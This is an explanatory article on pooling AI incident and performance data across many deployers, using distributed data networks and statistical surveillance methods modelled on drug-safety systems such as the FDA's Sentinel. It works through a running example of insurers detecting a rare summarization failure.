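# Pooling incident and performance data across AI deployers without centralizing it

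## Why one organization cannot see a rare AI failure

Pooling AI incident data means combining evidence of AI failures from many deployers to find failures too rare for any one of them to recognize. Deployers are organizations that use an AI system in their own work or services, and developers are those that train or supply it. Deployers hold much of the evidence in records such as patient files, customer complaints and software logs, which they are reluctant to share because of privacy law, contracts, competition and the risk of lawsuits. Drug regulators, airlines and security companies faced this problem long before AI tools were common, and they developed several ways to learn from many organizations' records without collecting them in one place.

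Suppose that 50 insurers use the same AI tool to summarize claims files, and that about once in 100,000 summaries the tool leaves out a fact that changes the decision. Each insurer runs 10,000 files a year through the tool. Together they can expect five serious failures in 500,000 summaries. If the failures fall at random, about 45 of the insurers will have none that year, four or five will have one, and most likely none will have two. An insurer with a single bad summary has little to go on, since a clerk may simply have uploaded the wrong file. Someone who could lay all five side by side might notice that the missing fact came from a scanned attachment every time. (How many uses it takes to tell such a pattern from chance is a question of statistical power, the chance that a test raises an alarm when the problem it looks for is real.)

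### Who holds which evidence

Pooling matters partly because no single party sees the whole chain from the model to the harm. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) write that even the companies in the chain have "only partial information". In their account, hosts (the cloud companies or developers that run a model on their servers) know which customers use the model and how much. Application providers, which build products on top of a model, know how people use those products. Users and the people affected by the output know what happened afterwards. Stein and Dunlop sort this information into model integration and usage, application usage, and impacts and incidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the same division.

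In the insurance example, only the deployer sees outcomes. It learns of the bad summary when a claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and the appeal is stored in a claims system that the developer cannot access.

The developer sees only model traffic, and only where it hosts the model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that hosting arrangements vary. OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and provides the application. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it for customers on its Azure servers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, so the usage data stay with many small hosts.

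Even a company that hosts the model has large gaps in what it can see. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same run of an AI agent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, repeats an earlier finding that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer keeps track and tells them.

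A developer can miss faults on its own servers. In August and early September 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse answers. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that what first looked like normal variation was caused by three separate bugs. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had not captured the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations users had not submitted as feedback. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described another round of complaints, about the coding tool Claude Code, which also ended in a published postmortem. In both cases, the faults were frequent enough for many users to notice. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses would be much harder to detect in the same traffic.

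The best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw mainly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that such sources over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. If an AI system leaves a fact out of an insurance summary, the error is unlikely to make the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders cannot analyze developers' internal incident records.

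Company disclosures provide little information about how often AI systems cause harm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Usage and impact after release were among the subjects companies were least open about. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examined 13 organizations and found more published information on usage than ever, but nothing from which the public could learn how common harms or serious incidents are.

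### Incidents, near misses and denominators

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside what its operator allowed. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, as when a claims examiner spots the missing fact before deciding. Definitions vary, which changes how many incidents are counted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near misses as one kind of incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main frameworks and found that the OECD and the EU AI Act tie their definitions to harm that has already happened.

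*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses the EU AI Act's definitions to classify the parties to each incident. Under the Act, a deployer uses a system "under its authority", while a provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. One company can be both. For example, a platform whose own chatbot answers the public is also the deployer of that chatbot.

Near misses matter because they are much more common than harmful failures. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody has established the ratio for AI. If it were close to 300 for the insurers' tool, the five failures would be accompanied by about 1,500 near misses, which would make the scanned-attachment problem much easier to find. But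 an examiner who catches an omission will probably correct it without reporting it, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

A count of incidents, however complete, says little without a denominator: the number of uses during which the failure could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues, who call this quantity "exposure", argue that any raw count mixes three things. In simplified form:

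*reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that people report*

If the insurers double their use of the tool, reports will double even though the tool is no more dangerous. If a newspaper covers one bad case and examiners start looking for others, reports will rise again.

Mengesha and colleagues' test case, chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm, shows how unstable counts can be. A search of the AI Incident Database gave a harm count of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only 12 entries matched for 2025, but they mixed six individual cases with reports of safety tests and composite entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users were affected. The two totals therefore can't show whether the risk changed. Mengesha and colleagues propose defining the question before counting: among these subjects exposed in this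 way, how many such events occur per period? For the insurers, that would be the number of decisions reversed because of an omitted fact, among all claims summarized by the tool, per year.

Only the insurers can answer this question. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same view on statistical grounds and recommends partnerships with deploying organizations as the most direct way to get the denominators for failure rates in any field.

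An organization can find events through passive reporting, which relies on people to report what they notice, or active surveillance, which searches routine records for events whether or not anyone reported them. An insurer using passive reporting would give its examiners a form to fill in. With active surveillance, it would search every claim reversed on appeal for facts that were in the file but missing from the summary, and the same search would give it the number of summaries. Either method produces a signal, a statistical or clinical hint of a problem that someone still has to investigate.

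Passive reporting can work very well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. But a bird strike is easier to notice than a sentence missing from an AI's output. Active surveillance can miss failures that people would notice, because someone must first describe a failure well enough for a program to find it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A network that relied only on automated searches could miss such incidents.

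### Four designs, by what leaves the organization

Existing schemes for pooling evidence differ most in what each member sends out. The table applies four designs to the insurers.

| Design | What leaves each insurer | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | An examiner's account of one bad summary | The claims file, and all the uses that nobody reported |
| Full data feed to a trusted third party | A running copy of the tool's logs and the claims outcomes | Very little |
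| Short technical indicator | A line giving the model version and the type of file that triggers the omission | The claims files and the history of the event |
| Query run locally | Two numbers: summaries made, and decisions reversed because of an omitted fact | All the records |

Only the local query avoids moving records. The other designs do move them, or extracts from them, and limit centralization in some other way.

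Written reports limit how much information leaves an organization, because they cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to describe. The standard example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. Wei and Heim note that it has received more than two million reports since 1975, and NASA removes identifying details from them. Unlike a number, a report can explain how something went wrong, but it doesn't include the total number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate.

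When members share a full data feed, protection depends on limiting who can see it. A trusted third party is a neutral body that receives members' confidential data and releases only combined findings. This is the most centralized of the four designs, but also the most flexible, because analysts can later use the data to answer questions nobody had anticipated. Members can reduce the detail in their data before sending it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop suggest a model for AI based on the aggregated data that payment companies already supply to the UK's Office for National Statistics.

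Cybersecurity companies commonly share technical indicators, such as the address an attack came from. An indicator is quick to send and reveals little about the sender. But it helps only after someone has understood the failure, and many AI failures may not reduce to an indicator. Wei and Heim observe that engineers can patch a security flaw, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model. For example, a model that summarized a scanned attachment incorrectly might summarize it correctly on the next attempt.

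The local query is part of a distributed data network, a group of organizations that keep their own records, run the same analysis on them and return only the results. A coordinating center writes the query and combines the answers. In the example, 45 insurers might each report 10,000 summaries and no failures, and the other five might each report 10,000 summaries and one failure. The center adds these up to five failures in 500,000 summaries without seeing any claims files. The total is meaningful only if all 50 insurers record summaries, appeals and reasons for reversal in the same way, which takes a good deal of work before the first query runs. Sharing only counts doesn't always protect privacy, because a count of one from a small insurer may point to a particular claimant.

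### Two meanings of "federated"

Engineers and policy writers both call such schemes federated, but they mean different things by it. In the technical sense, data stay where they are and only results computed from them are shared. *SECUREVENT* (2026), a design for security monitoring, has each site submit model updates or summary statistics instead of raw event logs. The updates also need protection. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026), which applies the method to detecting anomalies in system logs, warns that the updates are "not inherently private", and *SECUREVENT* adds that an attacker could submit poisoned ones.

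The institutional sense of "federated" is looser. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls for a "federated" framework and defines it as a centralized one. A single government authority would set minimum requirements, and agencies and private bodies would adapt them to their own fields. Organizations would have to report some incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report too. All reports would go to an independent outside body, so only the administration of the rules would be distributed.

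Dixon and Frase draw their main argument from health care, where US states adopted different versions of a national list of serious reportable events, making it difficult to combine their data into a national dataset. They expect the same problem with AI if each regulator writes its own rules, and the two main public databases of AI incidents already classify harm in incompatible ways. A follow-up from CSET therefore proposes that every report include the same standard information, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm and the technical data.

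The argument for common definitions is strong and applies equally to a distributed data network, where 50 different definitions of "serious failure" would make the total worthless. But Dixon and Frase's framework would not solve the insurers' problem. It explicitly excludes companies' internal bug tracking, help desk tickets and customer complaints, where most traces of a rare failure would be. It would make reports comparable only after somebody had recognized an incident and reported it.

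Getting companies to share incidents has proved difficult. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments each to collect incidents and share them, in what he too calls a federated ecosystem. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this ecosystem has not developed as he hoped. He writes that companies are in many ways the best placed to document AI failures, but that a written record of harm may become evidence against the company that made it. Keeping the records in-house does not remove that worry, because a court can order the company to produce them.

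## How much data it takes to detect a rare failure

The number of uses a network must pool depends on how rare the failure is and how small a change its members want to catch. Suppose each of the 50 insurers now runs 20,000 claims files a year through the shared tool, for a total of one million summaries. The failure rate is still 1 in 100,000 until the developer ships an update that doubles it. One insurer would almost certainly miss the change. All 50 together would probably catch it within a year if they recorded most of the failures.

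### What a year without failures proves

An insurer that has seen no failures cannot conclude that the tool never fails. If the tool fails at rate p, the chance of n summaries without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n summaries without a failure, a deployer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

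If a single insurer sees no failures in a year's 20,000 summaries, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/20,000, or 15 in 100,000, which is 15 times the normal rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 summaries without a failure, or 15 years of one insurer's work. The 50 insurers together process that many in under four months, but at the normal rate they should expect about three failures in that time.

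*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical researchers, recommends the rule but warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. Insurers have particular reason to worry about missed failures, because a bad summary that nobody checks is recorded as a success.

### Setting the alarm

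Once failures do appear, the members have to decide how many are too many. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events are rare and independent of one another. If a network expects μ failures, the chance of seeing exactly k is:

*P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!*

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. At the normal rate, the 50 insurers expect 10 failures a year, but they will see exactly 10 in only about one year in eight. In about 92% of years they will see from 5 to 15, so any count in that range is unremarkable.

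Suppose they set the alarm at 16 failures. The count reaches 16 by chance in 4.9% of normal years, which is the false-alarm rate. After the update they expect 20 failures, and the count has an 84% chance of reaching 16, which is the test's statistical power. They could lower the alarm to 14 and raise the power to 93%, but then it would go off in 14% of normal years.

A single insurer expects 0.2 failures in a normal year and 0.4 after the update. If it treats the first failure as an alarm, it will have a false alarm in 18% of normal years. If it waits for a second failure, its power, or chance of detecting the increase, is only 6%. The table shows how power grows as more insurers join. Each alarm is set at the lowest count that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

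| Who pools | Expected failures, normal rate | Expected failures, doubled rate | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 insurer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.8% | 6% |
| 10 insurers | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% |
| 25 insurers | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 50 insurers | 10 | 20 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 50 insurers that record one failure in ten | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% |

Running 50 separate alarms and comparing the results would be a poor substitute for pooling the counts. Each alarm has a false-alarm rate of only 1.8%, but in a normal year there is a 59% chance that at least one of the 50 goes off.

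The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, since examiners often correct a bad summary without logging it. If the records capture one failure in ten, 50 insurers have no more statistical power than five insurers with complete records. Getting back to 84% power would take 500 insurers, or ten years. Improving the records may be easier than recruiting 450 more insurers. Drug surveillance is also limited more by missing data fields than by sample size. Adding random noise to protect privacy would reduce power further.

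Incomplete recording distorts comparisons over time less if the share of failures recorded stays constant. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute counts for this reason. But news of an update may prompt examiners to look harder and so record a larger share.

### What testing can find before release

Detecting that a failure rate has doubled takes far less data than measuring the rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. The insurers would need ten years to process that many files, and running that many tests would usually cost a developer too much.

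For some tasks, testers can detect rare failures with far fewer runs. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on school math problems generated from templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that a few inputs accounted for most of the failures. In one template, about 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. By concentrating their tests on such inputs and then correcting for the uneven sampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. But this method requires problems that a program can generate and mark automatically, which is difficult to do for tasks like reviewing a folder of claims correspondence.

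Deployment simulation comes closer to real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the older model's answers and generates new ones with the model it plans to release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about 13 times in a sample that size. However, the researchers had to exclude conversations with file attachments, so they could not have found errors triggered by scanned attachments.

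A deployed model often handles orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this gap by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behavior, even when the likelihood is tiny, and extrapolating to the worst queries that a larger number of users would send. The testers still have to know which behavior to measure.

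### Uncertain baselines and uneven sites

The alarm at 16 assumes that the insurers know they should expect 10 failures. In practice, they would have to estimate this from past records. If they have only one earlier year of records, which may itself have been lucky or unlucky, they must compare two uncertain counts. With the same 5% limit on false alarms, their chance of detecting a doubling falls from 84% to about 50%.

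A longer history makes the baseline more certain. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) recommends that vaccine-safety analysts allow for uncertainty in the baseline when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. To treat their baseline as known, the insurers would therefore need about five years of records from an unchanged tool, but developers update most AI tools far more often than that.

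Even a long history can mislead if something other than the product changed. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of weekly monitoring in the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what the team expected. In the raw data from each site, the team found strong trends in seizure rates over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. An insurer that installed better software for logging appeals could get a similarly misleading result.

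Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* using negative controls, which are outcomes the product almost certainly does not cause. For the 2009 swine flu vaccine they chose 93, including bruised toes. When they compared vaccinated people with the previous year's rates, many of these outcomes appeared linked to the vaccine. Comparing each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks came much closer to finding no effect. As a negative control, the insurers could use appeals that succeeded because the claimant sent new evidence. If those also rose after the update, something other than the tool had probably changed.

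Differences between sites can also make the overall failure rate misleading. Say that half the insurers handle simple claims, with 0.5 failures per 100,000 summaries, and the other half handle complex ones, with 1.5. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. If the complex-claims insurers triple their volume, the overall rate rises to 1.25 per 100,000, although the tool has not become worse for anyone. To avoid misreading such a rise, the coordinating center should calculate the expected number of failures for each site separately and then add them up.

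Pooling can also dilute a failure that affects only a few members. If the update doubled the rate at only the five insurers that receive many scanned attachments, the group's expected count would rise from 10 to 11, and the alarm at 16 would have a 9% chance of detecting the change. If the rate at those five rose tenfold, the pooled alarm would have a 79% chance of detecting it, compared with 99% for an alarm on the five alone. Kim and colleagues found that failures can depend heavily on particular inputs, so the center has good reason to ask for results by site and file type as well as the total.

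### Failures that arrive together

The Poisson formula assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. This assumption is doubtful when insurers share a model, because the same input can make the tool fail at many of them at once. For example, a chain of repair shops might send them all the same badly scanned form.

If failures arrive in batches of five, ten failures a year means two batches a year. Four batches would set off the alarm at 16 failures, and chance alone produces four or more in 14% of normal years. If the insurers raise the alarm threshold to 25 failures, the false-alarm rate returns to about 5%, but the power to detect a doubling falls to 37%. Fifty deployers of one model may therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent sources would. But a batch is easier to explain than five unrelated errors, because someone can compare the files and see what they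 have in common.

### Checking the count as it grows

A full year is too long to wait before checking the count, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of normal years. Repeated checks of a running total reuse much of the same data, so the risk rises less, but it still climbs well above 5%.

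Vaccine-safety analysts deal with this using the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, the test compares how probable the observed count is under two assumptions: that the failure rate is normal, and that it is raised by whatever amount fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the logarithm of this ratio. When the observed count c is above the expected count μ, it is:

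*log-likelihood ratio = μ − c + c × ln(c ÷ μ)*

When the count is at or below what the network expected, the result is zero. The network raises an alarm if the result ever reaches a critical value, which analysts set in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole surveillance period is 5%. If the network expects 10 failures over that period, the critical value is 3.47.

The insurers expect five failures by the middle of the year. If they have seen 11, the formula gives 2.67 and they continue, but at 12 it gives 3.51 and they raise the alarm. At the end of the year, raising the alarm takes 20 failures, compared with 16 for a single test, because the limit has to be stricter when the insurers can also stop early.

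According to Kulldorff and Silva's tables, this test has 68.5% power to detect a doubling. When it raises an alarm, it does so after 4.13 expected failures on average, or about five months into the insurers' year. A second year of surveillance would raise the power to 92%. Kulldorff and Silva argue that extending surveillance is cheap once a system is running, while detecting a problem a few weeks sooner can protect many people who use the product outside the network.

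The basic version of the test can be too sensitive at the start, when a single failure within about ten hours of the update would trigger an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three failures before any alarm improves the test overall. Ruling out alarms based on one or two failures allows a lower critical value later, and the power rises to 73.3% with a slightly shorter average wait for an alarm.

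*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the test on health records from about eight million insured people. The test detected four of five known drug risks and raised no alarm for two control drugs. But correcting for repeated testing does not fix a biased comparison. In the swine flu data, Schuemie and colleagues found that correcting for systematic error made more difference than correcting for repeated testing.

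Records can also change after an alarm. A reversed claim might first look like the tool's fault and later turn out to be a clerk's mistake. Silva and Maro give an example with four adverse events, all in the risk period just after vaccination. A result that extreme has a 1.2% chance of arising by luck. If a correction later places one of the events outside the risk period, the chance of a result as extreme as the corrected one is 11%, and the alarm should not have gone off. They propose that analysts decide beforehand how many such corrections to expect and set the alarm threshold high enough to allow for them.

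### Watching for many failures, including unknown ones

A network would want to track other kinds of failure besides omitted facts. If it tracked 100 kinds, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have about five false alarms in a normal year. To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, it would have to lower the rate for each test to 0.05%. For a failure that the insurers expect to see 10 times a year, the number of cases needed to trigger an alarm would then rise from 16 to 23, and the chance of detecting a doubling would drop from 84% to 28%. A network can avoid much of this loss by testing a short list of serious failures strictly and treating alarms on the rest as reasons to read the files.

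No list covers failures that nobody has thought of, but the Good-Turing estimator, a method from the 1950s, gives a rough idea of how common they are. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10 kinds have each appeared once in the insurers' million summaries, the chance that the next summary contains a new kind is about 1 in 100,000.

The standard estimator assumes a fixed sample size. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound that stays valid however often a tester checks it. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, this method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checks. Li and colleagues designed it for developers deciding when to stop testing, but a network could use it on pooled records if members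 could tell whether two failures were of the same kind. In its basic form, it also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, which is less likely in live use than in a test.

### When nobody knows how many uses there were

All of these calculations need a denominator, and many surveillance systems lack one. The largest example in US drug safety is the Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which collects reports from patients, health professionals and manufacturers. On March 11, 2026, the agency launched a public dashboard for FAERS, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, found that the dashboard held 32.8 million reports on its first day, 2.9 million of them involving a death.

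The system has no reliable data on how many people took each drug. The arthritis drug Humira had about 663,000 reports and aspirin about 492,000, but these figures reflect sales and reporting habits as well as danger. About 38% of reports lacked the patient's age. Lakhan also had to count products by exact name, so spelling variants of one drug could appear as different products. An AI incident database would have the same problem with the names of model versions.

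Because the denominator is missing, analysts compare reports with other reports. This method, called disproportionality analysis, looks for a type of problem that makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. The table shows an example using an imaginary database of complaints about summarizing tools.

| | Reports of an omitted fact | Reports of any other problem |
|---|---|---|
| The insurers' tool | 30 | 270 |
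| All other tools | 200 | 9,800 |

For the insurers' tool, the odds that a report concerns an omitted fact are 30 to 270. For the other tools, they are 200 to 9,800. Dividing one by the other gives the reporting odds ratio:

*(30 ÷ 270) ÷ (200 ÷ 9,800) ≈ 5.4*

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6 to 8.1. Analysts usually treat a result as a signal when the lower end of the interval is above 1, and they often also require a minimum number of reports.

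The ratio does not depend on how many people use the tool or how many of them report problems, as long as they report all kinds of problems equally. If the insurers' examiners sent in half as many reports of every kind, the ratio would still be 5.4. But it would also stay at 5.4 if the update made every kind of failure twice as common, so disproportionality analysis cannot detect that a tool has become worse if all its failures increase in the same proportion.

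The ratio has other known biases. Publicity, lawsuits and regulators' warnings about one kind of failure can encourage people to report that kind, which raises the ratio without any change in the product. Many reports about another product can also mask a real problem. If a scandal involving a rival tool added 1,800 reports of omitted facts to the bottom row, the ratio for the insurers' tool would fall from 5.4 to 0.5, hiding the signal. Masking could be especially common with AI because many competing products run on the same underlying model, and if they all share a fault, none will have an unusually high ratio.

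### Press reports against mandatory reports

Public databases of AI incidents have no built-in denominator either, and they depend on what journalists choose to cover. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (ICML 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters. They studied self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

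The study compared monthly counts from the AI Incident Database with the state's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper gives this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.) The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, and the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for press delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant relationship.

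Abraham and colleagues then used a set of rules, based on the level and trend of the counts, to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". They did this separately for each source. The two sources led to the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

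*(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062*

The database also did not reliably show when conditions changed. An algorithm for detecting abrupt shifts found five in the state's data and three in the database, and only two matched.

The mismatch may be partly because the sources cover different events, as the database includes crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision. Sparse counts also make any comparison noisy. In both fields the paper covers, self-driving cars and deepfakes, the variance of the database counts was at least 12 times the mean. The variance would equal the mean under a Poisson distribution, and it is five times the mean in the batches-of-five example. Still, crashes of self-driving cars get far more press coverage than errors in office software, so press-based counts are likely to be even less reliable for most deployers' failures.

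Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. The decline was not statistically significant, but without the mileage data nobody could have tested whether the cars were getting safer.

The database's counts also depend on its editors' work. It gained 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 36%. During the earlier quarter, its editor was running concentrated searches of Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). Atherton (2026) writes that the later batch includes a collection of reports from Kosovo and that many entries describe older events. An alarm based on the number of new entries would have responded to the editor's searches.

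The descriptions in these databases are more useful than the totals. Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports instead of counting them, and identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious accident. Two of these events coincided with important shifts in the state's data. Abraham and colleagues read the reports themselves, so we don't yet know whether an independent panel that had not seen the state's figures would reach the same conclusions.

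## Drug and vaccine safety networks that query data where it lies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no reliable count in its reporting database of how many people took each drug. Health insurers do, because they pay for the prescriptions, and they also pay for the hospital stay if a drug makes someone ill. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build an active surveillance system that could draw on the records of at least 100 million people. The FDA built Sentinel, a distributed data network of insurers and health systems.

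The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008, tested it in a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and opened the full system in February 2016. By October 2025 the network covered 138.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025), and held 25.2 billion records of dispensed prescriptions. Its members, which the FDA calls data partners, include the insurers Aetna and Humana and several branches of the health system Kaiser Permanente. The Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute leads the Sentinel Operations Center, which coordinates the network.

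### How a Sentinel query works

Long before a safety question comes up, each partner converts its records to a common data model, an agreed table structure and set of definitions that lets one program run on every member's records. One insurer might keep the date, drug and quantity of a prescription in three separate systems, while another keeps them in one. After the conversion, both have a table of dispensed drugs with the same columns, and matching tables for diagnoses, procedures and periods of insurance cover. The converted copy stays with the partner, which controls who can use it.

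The FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* describes the remaining steps. Suppose the agency wants to know how often children who take beta-blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs, develop dangerously low blood sugar. FDA staff and the coordinating center define exactly which ages and drug codes to include, which diagnosis codes count as low blood sugar, and how many days after a prescription an event still counts. The center writes these rules into a program and sends it to each partner. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns de-identified results, such as the number of children who took the drug and the number who then had the diagnosis. The center combines the results in a report for the FDA, which has no direct access to the partners' data.

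The denominator depends on the table of insurance periods. If a family changes insurers in March, a hospital stay in April will not appear in the first insurer's records. A program that ignored the change would count April as a month without harm. The insurance dates let the program count only the months in which a harm would have produced a bill to that insurer.

Some individual records do leave the partners. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, explains in its privacy assessment of Sentinel that some analyses need person-level information. For these analyses, partners remove direct identifiers and send the records to the coordinating center. After an alert, for example, investigators can retrieve the medical histories of the patients whose records triggered it.

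Outsiders can check Sentinel's methods more easily than its results. The coordinating center publishes its analysis code, and anyone with records in the same format can run it. But when participants in one public consultation asked for access to verify findings independently, the FDA replied that its agreements with partners currently allow only the agency to have access. Drug companies can use part of the network through a separate foundation.

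### What Sentinel has found

The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) is the most recent full account and covers 2022 to 2024. In that period, the FDA advanced 86 studies through the network and used it to evaluate 11 safety signals in drugs already on sale.

The beta-blocker question, one of the 11, began with a published report of one infant whose blood sugar fell severely during treatment with the beta-blocker nadolol. Doctors give children various beta-blockers for uses the FDA has not approved, so the agency knew little about how many children took them or how often this reaction occurred. The FDA used Sentinel to estimate both. After weighing the results with its own adverse event reports, published cases and poison-center data, it approved new warnings for the whole class of drugs.

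Data from a small pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, which help people with sleep disorders stay awake, might cause heart defects in babies. Sentinel analyses have so far found no association with heart defects or, in a later analysis, with other birth defects.

The network has also helped the FDA remove a safety rule. The schizophrenia drug clozapine can dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count, so a special program required regular blood tests and documentation of the results. Analysts used Sentinel to measure how many patients had the tests and how many developed dangerously low counts. After seeing these findings, an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was not necessary for safe use, and the program ended in June 2025.

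FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies about the fees they pay, reports 784 completed analyses and 12 label changes since 2016. Label changes are a poor measure of the analyses' value, because many analyses only measure who takes a drug, and some of the most useful lead to no action. In 17 of the studies from 2022 to 2024, Sentinel's evidence helped the FDA conclude that it did not need to act.

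### Searching for harms nobody has suspected

Most Sentinel studies test a harm that somebody already suspects. The FDA looks for unsuspected harms with TreeScan, free software that searches a large set of diagnoses at once. Diagnosis codes form a tree, in which a broad branch such as nervous system disorders divides into narrower ones such as seizures, and those divide again. TreeScan compares observed with expected events at every level. The broad levels can reveal a harm that doctors have recorded under several related codes, none of which looks unusual alone, while the narrow levels can reveal a specific problem hidden within a broad category.

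The insurers could arrange their failures in the same way. Suppose they expect 10 omitted facts in a year, find 16, and sort them by where each missing fact was. The score is the log-likelihood ratio from the vaccine-safety test described earlier.

| Branch | Expected | Observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All omitted facts | 10 | 16 | 1.52 |
| Scanned attachments | 3 | 9 | 3.89 |
| Emails | 3 | 3 | 0 |
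| Typed letters | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The scanned attachments stand out more clearly than the total. But with enough branches, one will have a high score by chance. TreeScan allows for this by simulating thousands of data sets in which the product has no effect and recording the highest score on the tree in each. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the real data produce an alert only if their highest score exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. This usually loses less statistical power than a separate correction for every branch, because overlapping branches contain many of the same events.

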